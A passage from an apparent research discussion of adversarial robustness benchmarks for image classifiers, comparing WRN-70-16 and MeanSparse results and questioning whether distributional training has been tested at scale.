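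Three older entries show how much the data can matter. CodeSOTA's *Adversarial Robustness* lists three versions of WRN-70-16, by Gowal and colleagues (2021) at 66.1%, Wang and colleagues (2023) at 70.7% and Peng and colleagues (2023) at 71.1%. The main change from the first to the second was a better image generator, and the score rose by 4.6 points, although other training settings also changed. The third altered the architecture. Most distributional methods gain less than 4.6 points over a well-tuned baseline.

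Bunzel reports 62.12% robust accuracy and 78.80% clean accuracy on ImageNet, at a radius of 4/255, for a large transformer network with MeanSparse. MeanSparse modifies an already trained robust network by suppressing small deviations of its features from their averages. On CIFAR-10 at an $L_2$ radius of 0.5, a MeanSparse network reaches 87.28% robust accuracy, about 30 points higher than ICNN-DRO.

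These scores do not rule out a benefit from distributional training, because nobody seems to have tested it at the same scale. The closest evidence is that the lead of Dong, Qu and colleagues' feature clouds shrank with a larger network and synthetic images. A shared budget would need the least extra training time to test at full scale, about 12%.
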